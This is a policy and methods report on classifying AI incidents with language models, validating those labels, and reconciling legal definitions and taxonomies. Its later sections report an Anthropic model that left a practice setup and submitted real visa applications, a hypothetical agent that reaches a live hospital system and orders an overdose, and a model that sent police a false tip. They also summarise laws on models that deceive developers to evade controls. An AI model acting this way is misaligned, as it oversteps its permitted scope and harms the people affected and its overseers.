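The program starts from the reports attached to each AIID incident. In the version Mylius described in April 2025, it sent a language model two requests per incident. For the first, the model summarised the incident, listed the harms and chose categories from MIT's Causal and Domain taxonomies. For the second, it rated how severe each harm was, using only the structured list of harms because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The program also saved a short justification for every decision, which helps people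 trace mistakes.

The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and software from Arcola AI classifies them. Assuming each request takes ten seconds, two requests per incident would take about nine hours in total. A person who spent ten minutes on each incident would need about 270 hours.

### From ten kinds of harm to thirteen

Mylius's severity scale covered ten kinds of harm based on CSET's taxonomy: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and harm to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Each has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The current scale, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge of what is true) and child sexual exploitation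 and abuse.

The team gives no date for the additions. A pilot study it published on 30 June 2026 still used ten kinds of harm, so the team probably added the other three during or after that study.

A language model makes it much easier to add a top-level category because it can reread every incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that its model has classified all of AIID's incidents on the thirteen-category scale. If so, a low count of psychological harm in 2018 means that the model checked that year's incidents and found few cases. The few incidents that CSET's annotators marked with psychological harm could provide a small check on the new labels if the two definitions of psychological harm are close enough.

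Earlier results are only partly available. An older *Harm Taxonomy* page with ten categories is still online, as is an older *Incident View* that gave a confidence rating for each classification. But the address of an earlier timeline now leads to MIT AI Risk Initiative text about thirteen categories. These pages have no version numbers. A researcher with a frozen copy of each run could compare the old and new labels for each incident.

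### Why raw agreement misleads

Researchers usually test a program's labels by comparing them with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of incidents on which the two agree, but this can be misleadingly high when almost every incident belongs in the same category. In the tracker's older results, only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*. A program that always answered "negligible" would have matched every other label.

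Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of incidents on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

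For example, a person and a program each decide whether 100 incidents caused environmental harm. Each answers "yes" for 5 incidents, but they have only 1 of those in common. They disagree on 8 incidents and agree on 92, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. By chance, both would answer "yes" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and "no" with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so *p*ₑ is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If each had answered "yes" for 50 incidents and they had still agreed on 92, *p*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84.

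For ordered categories such as severity levels, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings. A disagreement between levels 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between levels 2 and 3.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight language models with two human reviewers who had backgrounds in AI research. The team chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of the seven domains in MIT's taxonomy and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers worked independently, followed the same instructions as the models, and used only the reports attached to each incident. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels.

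As a baseline, the team first measured how well the reviewers had agreed before their discussion, then measured how well each model agreed with the consensus. It used weighted kappa for the two taxonomies with ordered levels and the percentage of exact matches for the other three.

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Measure | How the models compared with the baseline under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
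| Harm severity (ten kinds of harm) | 100 | Weighted kappa | Several reached or passed it |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa | Much worse; four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict |
| Causal | 30 | Exact match | All eight passed it comfortably |
| Domain | 10 | Exact match | Most were close to it, and one was clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Exact match | The models that fell short did so by about one incident |

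The reviewers agreed only modestly with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity (conventionally called "fair") and 0.56 for the EU AI Act levels ("moderate"). The low score for severity isn't surprising, since CSET's annotators also had trouble agreeing on less tangible harms. But with a human baseline this low, a model can reach it without being very reliable.

To improve the results for the EU AI Act, the team used one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to analyse the models' stated reasoning. It proposed five clarifications to the prompt (the models' written instructions). With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. The team concluded that classification by language model has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and is a viable way to expand the tracker.

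The pilot is large enough to expose a serious failure, such as the results for the EU AI Act, but too small to show that a model is as good as an expert. On a taxonomy with one rating per incident, changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points. If a model matches the consensus on 8 incidents out of 10, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The team acknowledges this and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

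The team also used the same ten incidents to revise the prompt and then to score the result, so some of the improvement may come from clarifications that suit those incidents and would help less with others.

The comparison with the human baseline is also biased in the models' favor. If two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree on only 68% of incidents (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that is right 70% of the time would match a perfectly accurate consensus on 70% of incidents, so it would appear to beat the human baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

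The pilot also does not test the three newest kinds of harm. The team planned a larger study that would set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking later updates. The tracker's site lists an article on agreement with experts as "forthcoming", and according to its overview page, no systematic validation study has been completed. People are already using the results, including in the 2026 World Disasters Report. TIME also reported on the tracker and noted that the approach had yet to be fully validated.

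### How a new model can move the counts

Reclassifying incidents with software adds another source of drift. In a hypothetical database, 200 of each year's 1,000 incidents involve a loss of privacy. In 2025 the editors use a model that finds 150 of these and wrongly adds 20 others, giving a count of 170. In 2026 they switch to a model that finds 190 and wrongly adds 60, giving 250. The recorded count rises by 47%, although neither the definition nor the actual number of privacy incidents has changed.

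The editors can avoid this false rise by running the new model on both years. But that changes the published figure for 2025 from 170 to 250, and anyone who cited the old figure needs to know why.

The tracker has already gone through such changes. In April 2025 Mylius's program used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so the model could have changed whenever Anthropic released a new one. By June 2026 the tracker used a specific version, Sonnet 4, and the team planned to reclassify the full archive with an updated model choice and revised prompts. The team hasn't stated which model and prompt produced the current thirteen-category labels.

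The older results suggest that some labels may have changed between runs. The AI Incident Database's own copy of the MIT labels covers 988 incidents, 42% of them intentional. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, the intentional share is 51%, and the other figures imply a total of roughly 1,220 incidents. If the labels for the first 988 incidents had stayed the same, about nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be intentional, yet only about six in ten would fall under "malicious actors". That is possible, but the software may instead have labelled some older incidents differently, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which happened.

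The published trends have changed too. An earlier *Timeline* reported that the shares of incidents involving fraud and false or misleading information had both risen every year since 2022. The current version mentions the rise in fraud but not the one in misleading information. The team doesn't explain whether that trend disappeared after reclassification or was cut to shorten the text.

A new model could even change which events enter the OECD's monitor, AIM. In an earlier version of the OECD's methodology, a small model, GPT-4o mini, removed events that seemed unrelated to AI incidents and hazards, and a larger one, GPT-4o, checked the rest. If a replacement for the small model let more events through, the total could rise without any increase in harm.

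Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, using 18 models and several versions of the prompts. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models they tested, and about half were wrong with small models.

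These rates don't transfer directly to incident counts, because the tasks mostly concerned political and social texts, the risk varied from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. It is more useful to know that conclusions were least reliable near the usual threshold for statistical significance, where error rates were close to 70%. A doubling in machine-labelled fraud cases therefore deserves more trust than a rise of a few per cent.

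Baumann and colleagues also found that higher accuracy reduced the risk but did not remove it. A model could agree with experts about as well as they agree with one another and still produce a misleading trend, especially if it made more mistakes on one year's incidents than another's. This could happen even if the same model classified the whole archive. For example, older incidents may have shorter reports, or the model may have learned about a famous old case during training and add facts that the attached reports don't contain.

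### What to record and how to test it

To explain a change in the counts, people need to know what produced each label. A database should therefore record at least the taxonomy version, exact model version, full prompt and run date. It should also save the text the model received, because editors keep adding reports to old incidents. The AI Incident Database helpfully marks the MIT labels on its incident pages as "Machine-Classified", but its description of the taxonomy doesn't give the model, prompt or date.

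The instructions for the model's output also matter. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the prompt called for the answer "No mitigation taken" both when a text reported no response to an incident and when it didn't describe an AI incident at all, so the 2,803 records with that answer mix the two cases. Another nine AIID records dropped out of the final classification because the model's output had an inconsistent format. The paper reports both numbers, so readers can allow for them, but a database that didn't log such failures would lose incidents without anyone noticing.

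Even with good records, editors may be unable to repeat an old run, because companies retire their models. Editors should therefore keep the old labels as well as the settings. An exact repeat is more likely if they use a model whose files they can download and store.

Repeating a run can also give different answers when nothing has changed. In MIT's pilot, the team ran each model three times on the same incidents. Ratings were consistent 94% of the time on average for Opus 4.6 and 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the 94% rate held across 1,600 incidents, roughly 100 could have an unstable label in any taxonomy with one rating per incident.

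Editors can detect a shift by keeping a fixed set of incidents that people have classified and running every new model or prompt on that set before using it on the archive. Suppose people put 40 of 200 incidents under "loss of privacy", the old program puts 34 there and the new one puts 50. Switching programs would then raise the privacy count by almost half. Editors can calculate a comparability ratio from the two programs' counts, as statisticians do for causes of death. Unlike the ratio, the human labels show which program is closer to people's judgement and which incidents each one misclassifies.

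A set of 200 incidents would give far more precise results than the pilot's ten. If a program matched people's classifications on 80% of the 200 incidents, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. At ten minutes per incident, two reviewers would need about 67 hours in total, and probably more if they applied several taxonomies. Rare categories would still have too few cases, so editors might add examples of those and report the results separately.

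The set must stay out of prompt development, or the program's scores on it will be misleadingly high. It also needs new incidents from time to time. A set from 2022 could show whether a program still correctly classifies incidents involving hiring software, but would reveal little about how it classifies those involving AI agents.

Editors can use several models to decide which other incidents people should check. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes three models that independently assigned 6,639 incidents to one of 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. The study treated labels as more certain when all three models agreed and incidents as ambiguous when the models couldn't converge. Reviewers could start with the ambiguous incidents, but they should still sample the others, since models that learned from similar text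 may make the same mistake.

For a single research question, human labels alone may be better. Baumann and colleagues found that using only 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when they combined human and machine labels without a statistical correction. However, real differences are easier to miss with a small sample, and also with the available corrections.

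### Counting answers to a question

Mengesha and colleagues use a language model without sorting incidents into a permanent taxonomy. An analyst writes a question in a format called SORT, which specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In their main example, US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the analyst asks how many of these conversations each year include a response that encourages them or fails to discourage them.

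A program then compares every incident in a database with the question and marks the subject and the risk event as a match, not a match or impossible to determine. It uses the same definition, model and prompt for both years. If the analyst rewrites the question, the program recounts both years, so no records stay classified under the old definition.

People still need to check the program's results. In AIM it found 8 matching incidents for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after people removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, only 1 individual case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. In AIID it found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two records, one about a company's statistics on its users and the other about chatbot personas on several platforms.

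Such counts are only a lower limit on harm, so Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on figures for chatbot use and safety. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the total number of relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. They class this trend as "mitigating", meaning exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. The other classes are "escalating", "concentrating", "receding" and "unclassifiable". After allowing for rough uncertainties, their simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59%.

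They also compared the program with several people on two questions, treating it as one more annotator and measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa. This is fairer than comparing it with a consensus, which is what MIT's pilot did. For injuries involving self-driving vehicles, the average kappa on whether an incident fully matched the question was 0.69 between the program and a person and 0.56 between people. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68.

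The program agreed with people less often on self-driving vehicles than those averages suggest. Its kappa with people was 0.51 on whether the risk event had occurred, compared with 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues tested one model once, with three or four people per question, and regard the test as a sanity check. They log the exact model used in each run, which matters because their trends are valid only if the method of measurement stays the same.

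### What biomedical curators let AI do

Biomedical curators have started using language models, mostly to help write and edit ontologies. The Gene Ontology and several other projects tested whether a model could write definitions for new terms. Aleksander and colleagues report that some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and that only the more expert curators noticed. An incident database that relied on inexperienced reviewers to check a model's work could miss similar errors.

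GO's editors have since deployed an AI agent that researches and drafts terms, with separate software to validate its changes, and were still evaluating it in late 2025. They are stricter about annotations. Most of GO's annotations come from automatic methods, but the editors don't currently accept predictions from newer AI systems that infer a protein's function from its sequence, because these aren't precise enough. Aleksander and colleagues recommend established statistical methods over language models for interpreting lists of genes.

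The OBO Foundry had not set rules on AI by April 2026. Its newsletter that month described training sessions on using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to generate and edit terms, and pointed curators to shared guidance on AI tools. It also listed validation, reproducibility and fitting AI into existing standards as unresolved challenges.

Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to open the source behind any AI-generated quotation, date or citation, and to separate what is in the source from what they infer. An editor can do this for one record, but checking 1,600 machine classifications this way would bring back most of the labour that the model saved. GO gives computational annotations their own evidence code so that users can exclude them from an analysis. As a similar compromise, an incident database could let researchers filter out machine labels that nobody has reviewed.

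## Should AI incidents have one shared taxonomy, or several linked by mappings?

A language model can reclassify a whole archive under any taxonomy, but people still have to decide which taxonomy to use. They could agree on one, or keep several and record how the categories correspond. The best option is probably to combine the two, mapping more detailed taxonomies to a short list of shared fields and broad categories. Legal definitions will never fully fit such a scheme, because legislators change them for reasons unrelated to keeping data comparable.

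### The case for several taxonomies

When AIID launched its first taxonomy in 2021, McGregor wrote that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth". People can reasonably classify the same incident differently, so AIID accepts several taxonomies, just as it attaches several news reports to one incident.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to people from one neighbourhood. An engineer wants to know that the training data was unrepresentative. A civil rights lawyer wants to know that most of the rejected applicants belonged to an ethnic minority, and an insurer wants to know what the bank may have to pay. A taxonomy designed for one of them would be of little use to the others.

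Sidhu and colleagues accept this argument for taxonomies but not for definitions. A legal definition of "incident" determines what a company must report, so conflicting definitions cause friction and someone eventually has to reconcile them. Taxonomies impose no such duties, so a database can use several to answer different questions.

The argument for several taxonomies is weaker when two of them are used to answer the same question. CSET's taxonomy and MIT's Domain Taxonomy both deal largely with harm, so a researcher who wants to count privacy harms has two sets of labels to choose from and no stated link between them. Annotators also have to divide their time among several taxonomies, and none of those hosted by AIID covers the whole database.

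### The case for a common core

The OECD uses a single definition of an AI incident in both its monitor and its reporting framework, which it intends as a global benchmark across industries. CSET's researchers start from the same definition in their proposal for mandatory reporting, but also include near misses. They propose standard components for every report: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the context.

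The European Commission has drafted its own template. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU wants its reporting to align with international efforts such as the OECD's monitor. Sidhu and colleagues compare the three sets of questions:

| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Product identifiers and software versions | How people were using it, how autonomous it was, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents such as model cards and datasheets |
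| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left to a final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
| The harm | Severity, and effects on users | Severity, and effects on groups such as children or businesses | Severity, plus other measures such as whether anyone can remedy the harm |

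All three cover physical, environmental and financial harm and try to measure its severity. That overlap is enough for a small common core, even though they collect different details about the system and the cause. But people also need to fill in the shared fields the same way. The Commission asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company might give the day it fixed the software and another the day the harm stopped.

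*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for sharing some categories. Banks and their regulators can watch for abnormal rises in losses such as fraud across institutions only because they have agreed on categories of loss. AI companies have no such agreed categories. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions with Claude. The first rate is a share of users, the second is a share of interactions, and the conditions they describe only partly overlap. No mapping could turn them into a single trend, so the companies would have to measure the same thing.

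### Who has to report what

Most laws define a narrower category than "AI incident", because the definition determines when a company must notify the authorities. In the table, "frontier" models are the most capable ones, and a model's weights are the numbers it learned in training.

| Definition | What it covers | Does it require harm? | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | AI leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Yes, with "hazard" as a separate category for plausible harm | No legal duty |
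| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Yes, with a partial exception for rights | Within 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | Yes, except for deception | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
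| New York's RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | Within 72 hours |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. When the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation opened, this duty was due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The bank still lists the guidance on serious incidents as a draft.

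A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. New York's legislators had planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, before they adopted California's definition. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the evaluation group METR. Companies that operate in both states will then follow the same definition but still have two deadlines to meet.

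The US has no general federal law that requires reporting of AI incidents, but in October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on training and testing AI agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control incident. A "control near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

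A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would go further towards a common vocabulary. Three members of the House introduced it on 18 June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). Under replacement text dated two days later, the standards agency NIST would bring companies, researchers and civil society together to define nine terms, including "incident", "hazard", "failure" and "misuse" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, 2026). It would also set up a national database of AI flaws, with voluntary reporting. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not harm follows. The bill has not become law, and by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had cleared over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena,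 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### One near miss under seven definitions

An event can be serious without fitting most of these definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August 2026 it submitted a total of 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them.

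In a similar hypothetical case with more at stake, a company in California is testing an agent based on a frontier model, and tells it to fill in a practice copy of a hospital's prescription form. The practice page doesn't load, so the agent finds the live system and orders ten times the correct dose for a real patient. A pharmacist notices and cancels the order. Nobody is hurt, no attacker is involved, and the agent doesn't try to hide what it did.

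| Definition | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | It includes events that nearly caused harm |
| OECD | Hazard | Harm was plausible but didn't occur |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Nobody suffered serious harm |
| SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident | There was no injury and no deception |
| RAISE Act | Not a critical safety incident | It uses California's definition |
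| US federal guidance | Control incident | The agent left the practice environment without instructions to do so |
| H.R. 9333 | Evidence of a flaw | The test setup let the agent reach a live system |

Under the federal guidance this is a full incident, although in ordinary language it is a near miss. It would have been a near miss under the guidance if, for example, a network filter had stopped the agent just before it reached the live form. A researcher who added up "near misses" from AIID and the federal agencies would be combining two kinds of event, because in AIID the term covers events that came close to harm, while the agencies use it for events that came close to a loss of control.

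Small changes to the facts would alter the legal result. If the patient had taken the overdose and become ill, the company might have to report a loss of control that caused injury under SB 53. If the agent had concealed the order from the company's monitoring software, the company might have to report the deception even though nobody was hurt. But that requirement applies only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. In the EU, the agent's access to the patient's records might raise a question about fundamental rights, and Gomez and colleagues argue that developers have no practical way to test for such infringements.

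The differences also affect which incidents get recorded. California's law wouldn't require the company to report the prescription error, so the state might never hear of it. A mapping between California's category and AIID's could explain why their counts differ, but it couldn't recover an event nobody recorded.

### Why a statute can't keep its terms fixed

The OBO Foundry requires a new identifier when a term's meaning changes substantially. Legislators usually keep the term and amend its definition, because other parts of the law refer to the term. If California decided that any loss of control was a critical safety incident, even without an injury, it could delete a few words from the definition, and the existing deadlines and penalties would apply to the new meaning. If it created a new term instead, it would also have to amend each of those provisions.

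A legal term can also change meaning while its wording stays the same. A court may interpret "serious harm" more broadly than companies had expected. The EU's definition refers to other laws on fundamental rights, so it covers more whenever the EU passes a new one. This flexibility is useful in a statute, since the public expects the law to respond to new problems, but it makes the statute's categories unreliable for counting incidents over many years.

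California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If legislators later widen the definition of a critical safety incident, the total could rise with no change in how AI systems behave.

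An incident database can deal with this by treating each version of a legal definition as a separate term, such as "critical safety incident (SB 53, 2025 text)". Annotators would record the facts each definition depends on, including whether anyone was injured and whether the model deceived its developer. Software could then work out which incidents qualify under each version. California's reports should contain some of the necessary information. According to the copy of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack, they must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

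### What a mapping contains

Biologists often publish mappings in a format called SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings. An SSSOM file is a table in which each row links two terms. The row gives their identifiers, the kind of match and how it was made, such as by a person's judgement or by a program that compares labels. It can also include the author, the date, the versions of both ontologies and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The details of who made a mapping, when and how are called its provenance.

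There are five common kinds of match:

- **Exact:** people can use the terms interchangeably.
- **Close:** the terms are similar enough to swap for some purposes.
- **Broad:** the second term is broader than the first.
- **Narrow:** the second term is narrower than the first.
- **Related:** the terms are connected in some other way.

The definitions above would give rows like these, with invented confidence scores:

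| First term | Match | Second term | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, "issue" (October 2026) | Broad | OECD, "hazard" (2024) | The OECD's term also includes narrow escapes | 0.90 |
| RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" (2026) | Exact | SB 53, "critical safety incident" (2025) | New York adopted California's definition | 0.95 |
| US guidance, "control incident" (October 2026) | Related | OECD, "AI incident" (2024) | Some control incidents cause no harm, and many harms involve no loss of control | 0.90 |

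The dates matter because a correct mapping can become wrong. If California amended SB 53 next year and New York didn't amend the RAISE Act, the exact match would still hold for the 2025 and 2026 texts but not for the laws in force.

The confidence score measures how sure a row's author is of the stated relation, not how close the two terms are in meaning. The third row has a score of 0.90 because its author is fairly sure that the terms are only related. A user who took the score to mean that the terms are 90% the same would wrongly treat them as near equivalents.

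Mappings let biologists combine data that they otherwise could not. The OBO Foundry describes the uPheno project, which links 12 ontologies of observable traits, each for a different species or group of species. uPheno's SSSOM files include matches between human and mouse traits. If a patient has an unexplained disease, software can use these matches to look for genes that cause similar traits in mice.

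Biologists have also built software, the Semantic Mapping Reasoning Assembler (SeMRA), that has gathered 43.4 million mappings from 127 sources, covering identifiers from 445 ontologies and databases. It stores provenance with each mapping and allows for different levels of trust in individual curators, whole sets of mappings and user feedback. Its developers found that combining the sources merged many redundant terms, especially for diseases and groups of proteins. The total doesn't show how many of the mappings are correct.

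AI taxonomies aren't ready for mapping on that scale, because many have no permanent identifiers, and a number such as MIT's 4.3 can refer to two different subdomains.

### How a chain of correct matches can go wrong

SeMRA also infers new mappings from existing ones. It can reverse a mapping: if A is broader than B, it infers that B is narrower than A. It can also chain mappings, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, it infers that A exactly matches C. This saves curators a lot of work, but it is unsafe for many inexact matches.

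Take the earlier example of 100 incidents of synthetic media misuse, of which 40 involved non-consensual sexual imagery, 50 involved impersonation fraud and 5 involved both. Suppose that three databases hold these incidents under different categories:

1. Database A has "non-consensual sexual imagery".
2. Database B has only the broader "synthetic media misuse".
3. Database C has "impersonation fraud".

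A's category has a broad match in B, and B's category has a narrow match in C. Both mappings are correct, but a program that follows the links and ignores the kind of match will map A's category to C's. A researcher who used the result to count fraud would include all 40 cases of sexual imagery, although only 5 involved fraud.

The kind of match determines what a program can safely infer:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
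|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | Exact match |
| Exact | Broad | C is broader than A |
| Broad | Broad | C is broader than A |
| Broad | Narrow | Nothing |
| Close | Close | Nothing certain |

A chain of close matches can fail more gradually. Suppose each category in the chain contains 100 incidents and shares 80 of them with the next. The first and third categories may then share only 60, the first and fourth 40, and the first and sixth none, even though every link in the chain is a close match.

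Errors build up even in chains of exact matches. If each mapping has a 90% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, all three mappings in a chain are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). SeMRA's records of provenance and confidence let users exclude inferred mappings or check the least certain one in a chain. An incident database that publishes mappings should likewise separate the ones a person checked from the ones software inferred.

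### Mapping to each other or to a hub

The MIT AI Risk Repository draws on 74 documents. If someone wanted to map each of their frameworks directly to every other, the number of pairs would be:

74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701

Mapping each framework to one central taxonomy, or hub, would take only 74 sets of mappings. Upkeep would also be easier, because a revision to one framework would mean checking one set instead of 73.

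Mapping frameworks through a hub loses any distinction that the hub doesn't contain. Suppose two frameworks each have a category for voice-cloning scams and another for fake investment adverts, but the hub has only "fraud". Each of the four categories has a broad match to "fraud". Going from one framework to the other through the hub therefore combines a broad match with a narrow one, which doesn't establish how the two categories are related. A direct mapping would show that the two voice-cloning categories are identical.

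Adding categories to the hub would fix this case, but a hub with every distinction from 74 frameworks would be as hard to agree on and maintain as a single universal taxonomy. It would also need frequent revision, and each change could affect all 74 sets of mappings. A hub therefore works best if it is small and changes rarely.

Direct mapping is also less difficult than it looks from the figure of 2,701 pairs. Most of the 74 frameworks have no incident records, so few people need to convert counts between them. If six taxonomies are in regular use, they form only 15 pairs. Their owners could map all six to a hub to get broad totals, and add direct mappings where researchers often need more detail, such as between the harm categories of AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD.

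### Liability and the split between security and safety

These technical problems are manageable if people want to share data. AIID's founder hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and link them, but this has mostly not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames legal liability and the different needs of people who work on security and safety.

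A plaintiff generally has to show harm to win damages, so a company that records the harms its AI causes is creating documents that a court could order it to hand over. This risk has become more pressing since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor says many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

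Hoefer makes the same point about reports to the government, since a candid report can reveal what a company knew and when. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police. The company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Accurate dates are essential for learning from the case, but a critic or a plaintiff would also look for them.

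Liability can affect mappings as well as records. Suppose a company files a conversation under "undesired output" because its lawyers don't want to link it to harm. If a public database maps that category to "psychological harm", the mapping makes that link anyway. Companies might therefore refuse to help with such a mapping, or choose categories too vague to map.

The other obstacle is that security and safety specialists use incident data differently. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain that security protects an AI system from outsiders, while safety protects outsiders from the system. Publishing the details of a security weakness may help attackers, whereas publishing a safety hazard helps others avoid it. The two groups therefore need different categories and different rules about who can see a report.

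McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents and to label the data clearly as such. Governments already have decades of experience with software vulnerabilities, and companies are less likely to resist. Under the replacement text of H.R. 9333, NIST's participants would consider classifications that distinguish security incidents from safety incidents.

Starting with security is politically realistic, but it would leave out much of what AIID records, including biased decisions and harm from chatbots. It might also miss the visa applications, because nobody had attacked the model and the department said its systems were never compromised. Events since McGregor wrote suggest governments may be able to move faster. The federal definition of a control incident covers an agent's own behaviour and doesn't require harm, so a company can report one without admitting that anyone was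 injured. A NIST workshop with more than 400 participants also considered attacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse and malfunction, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). But the guidance is voluntary and covers mainly training and testing, so it is weak evidence that companies will report harm to their customers.

Aviation shows that reporting can work despite the threat of punishment. The US aviation regulator has NASA run one of its voluntary reporting systems. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it can promise anonymity and some protection from penalties. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely both encourage learning and hold companies responsible, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to someone who can fine them. Most industries they studied run several systems. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least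 eight voluntary programmes at the aviation regulator alone, for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. They also discuss a federated approach, in which governments, companies and non-profits run separate systems but follow one reporting standard. This is closer to a common core with mappings than to a single taxonomy.

### Could AI have its own OBO Foundry?

The pessimistic view is that the Foundry depends on conditions that don't exist in AI. Its members are mostly scientists, who benefit when others reuse their terms and don't risk a lawsuit by defining one. An AI equivalent would have to deal with companies that fear liability, legislatures it can't bind and security agencies that keep some reports secret. Even in biology, the Foundry's members never came close to defining every term only once. AI also has too few willing maintainers, as CSET's departure showed,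 and AIID has little money.

The Foundry's members share definitions, which is much less risky than sharing records of one's own failures. AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor all rely largely on public information, so their editors could agree on core categories, permanent identifiers and mappings without any company disclosing anything. Such an agreement could develop at ETSI or ISO, two international standards bodies. McGregor reports that the OECD's framework has already prompted work on incident standards at both.

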